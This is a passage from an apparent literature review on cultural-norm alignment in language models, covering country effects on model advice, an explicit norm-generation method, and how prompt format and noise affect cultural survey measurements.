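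On average, the models allowed preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings, and enforced norms more often in most of Asia and the Middle East. The scenario's country mattered far more than the characters' age or gender. This could be stereotyping, but the country was also the strongest influence on people's choices when the researchers gave such scenarios to 200 participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

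Compared with the participants, Qwen, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama chose the norm too often, while OLMo chose the preference much too often. Every model identified poorly which scenarios divided people, and the best correlation was 0.24. The participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. Someone who lives with a norm probably knows many acceptable exceptions, and a model that treats the norm as a fixed fact about the country will miss them.

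### Supplying the norm explicitly

If models follow stated norms so readily, developers could try to supply the right ones. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write the norms relevant to a request and passed them to a second model, which wrote the answer. For example, when a user asks for advice on sunscreen, the first model might add what local people expect visitors to wear.

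On SafeWorld, a set of culturally sensitive questions, the method raised the share of answers that included at least one relevant norm from 52.4% to 76.8%. It helped all 14 answering models tested, and small ones most. In a human check of 50 questions, the share rose from 51% to 73%, but an untrained version of the norm-writing model, shown three examples, reached 75%. These results are good evidence that explicit norms help, but the human check provides little evidence that the special training is necessary.

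The method depends on the deference that *The Culture Within* warns about. If the first model writes a false norm, the second will probably repeat it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no measure of confidence and no way to resolve conflicts between norms. They also took their training norms from the norm-following options in *Whose Norms?*, which don't teach a model when someone may reasonably decline. A useful test would give the second model a mix of true and false norms and count how many false ones reach the user.

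### Do the measurements depend on the format?

Many studies in this field use survey questions, and models' answers can change for trivial reasons. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 opinion questions and changed only the order of the options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. The shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between real countries.

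They also re-examined an earlier claim that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. A four-point scale forced GPT-4o to prefer one country's people over another's, and its answers produced a ranking of countries. When the scale had a neutral option, GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared such noise with the differences between models. For each model and question, they calculated

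$$\text{NSR}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}},$$

where the $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations between repeated answers, between versions of the prompt, and between the average answers of different models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, which means there was more noise than signal. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about as far apart as some countries. However, the ratio is also high when models simply agree with one another, so it shows how hard it is to tell models apart and says little about what they have in common. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map were on its self-expression side, as earlier studies had found.

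Other studies found more stable answers. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models answered 18 survey items in both original and reworded form, and the average scores correlated at 0.99. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) obtained steadier results by combining 6 to 20 wordings of each question. These results are consistent with those of Khan and colleagues, because rewording a question is a smaller change than reordering the answers or removing the neutral one. Researchers disagree about the direction in which fixed options distort the results. Of the studies that *GYROval* (2026) reviews, one found that answers became almost random after correcting for the order of the options, while another found stronger cultural effects when models could answer freely.

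The main findings on everyday norms hold despite this objection. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test with a direct question and with a scale from 0 to 100. In every model and version, the spread stayed between 39% and 55% of the real one, and the correlations stayed between 0.21 and 0.33. The American default also seems well supported, since it appears in ratings, written advice and internal measurements. Claims that a particular model resembles a particular country are much less secure.

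The finding that models defer to stated norms also holds up, because it appeared both in free advice and in a choice between two options. In the two-option test, all three models scored below the 50% expected from guessing when they were given a contradictory norm. But the exact rates changed so much with the source of the claim that they are not fixed properties of the models.

The ranking of models in *Whose Norms?* is the most doubtful result. In the main test, Llama allowed personal preferences most often and Mistral almost never did. But when Borah and colleagues gave the models the same questions as the human participants, Llama followed norms more than the participants did, and Mistral was among the models closest to the participants. Both tests also forced a choice between norm and preference, so a model could not recommend leaving a little food and praising the cook, as many guests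 in Ukraine might do.
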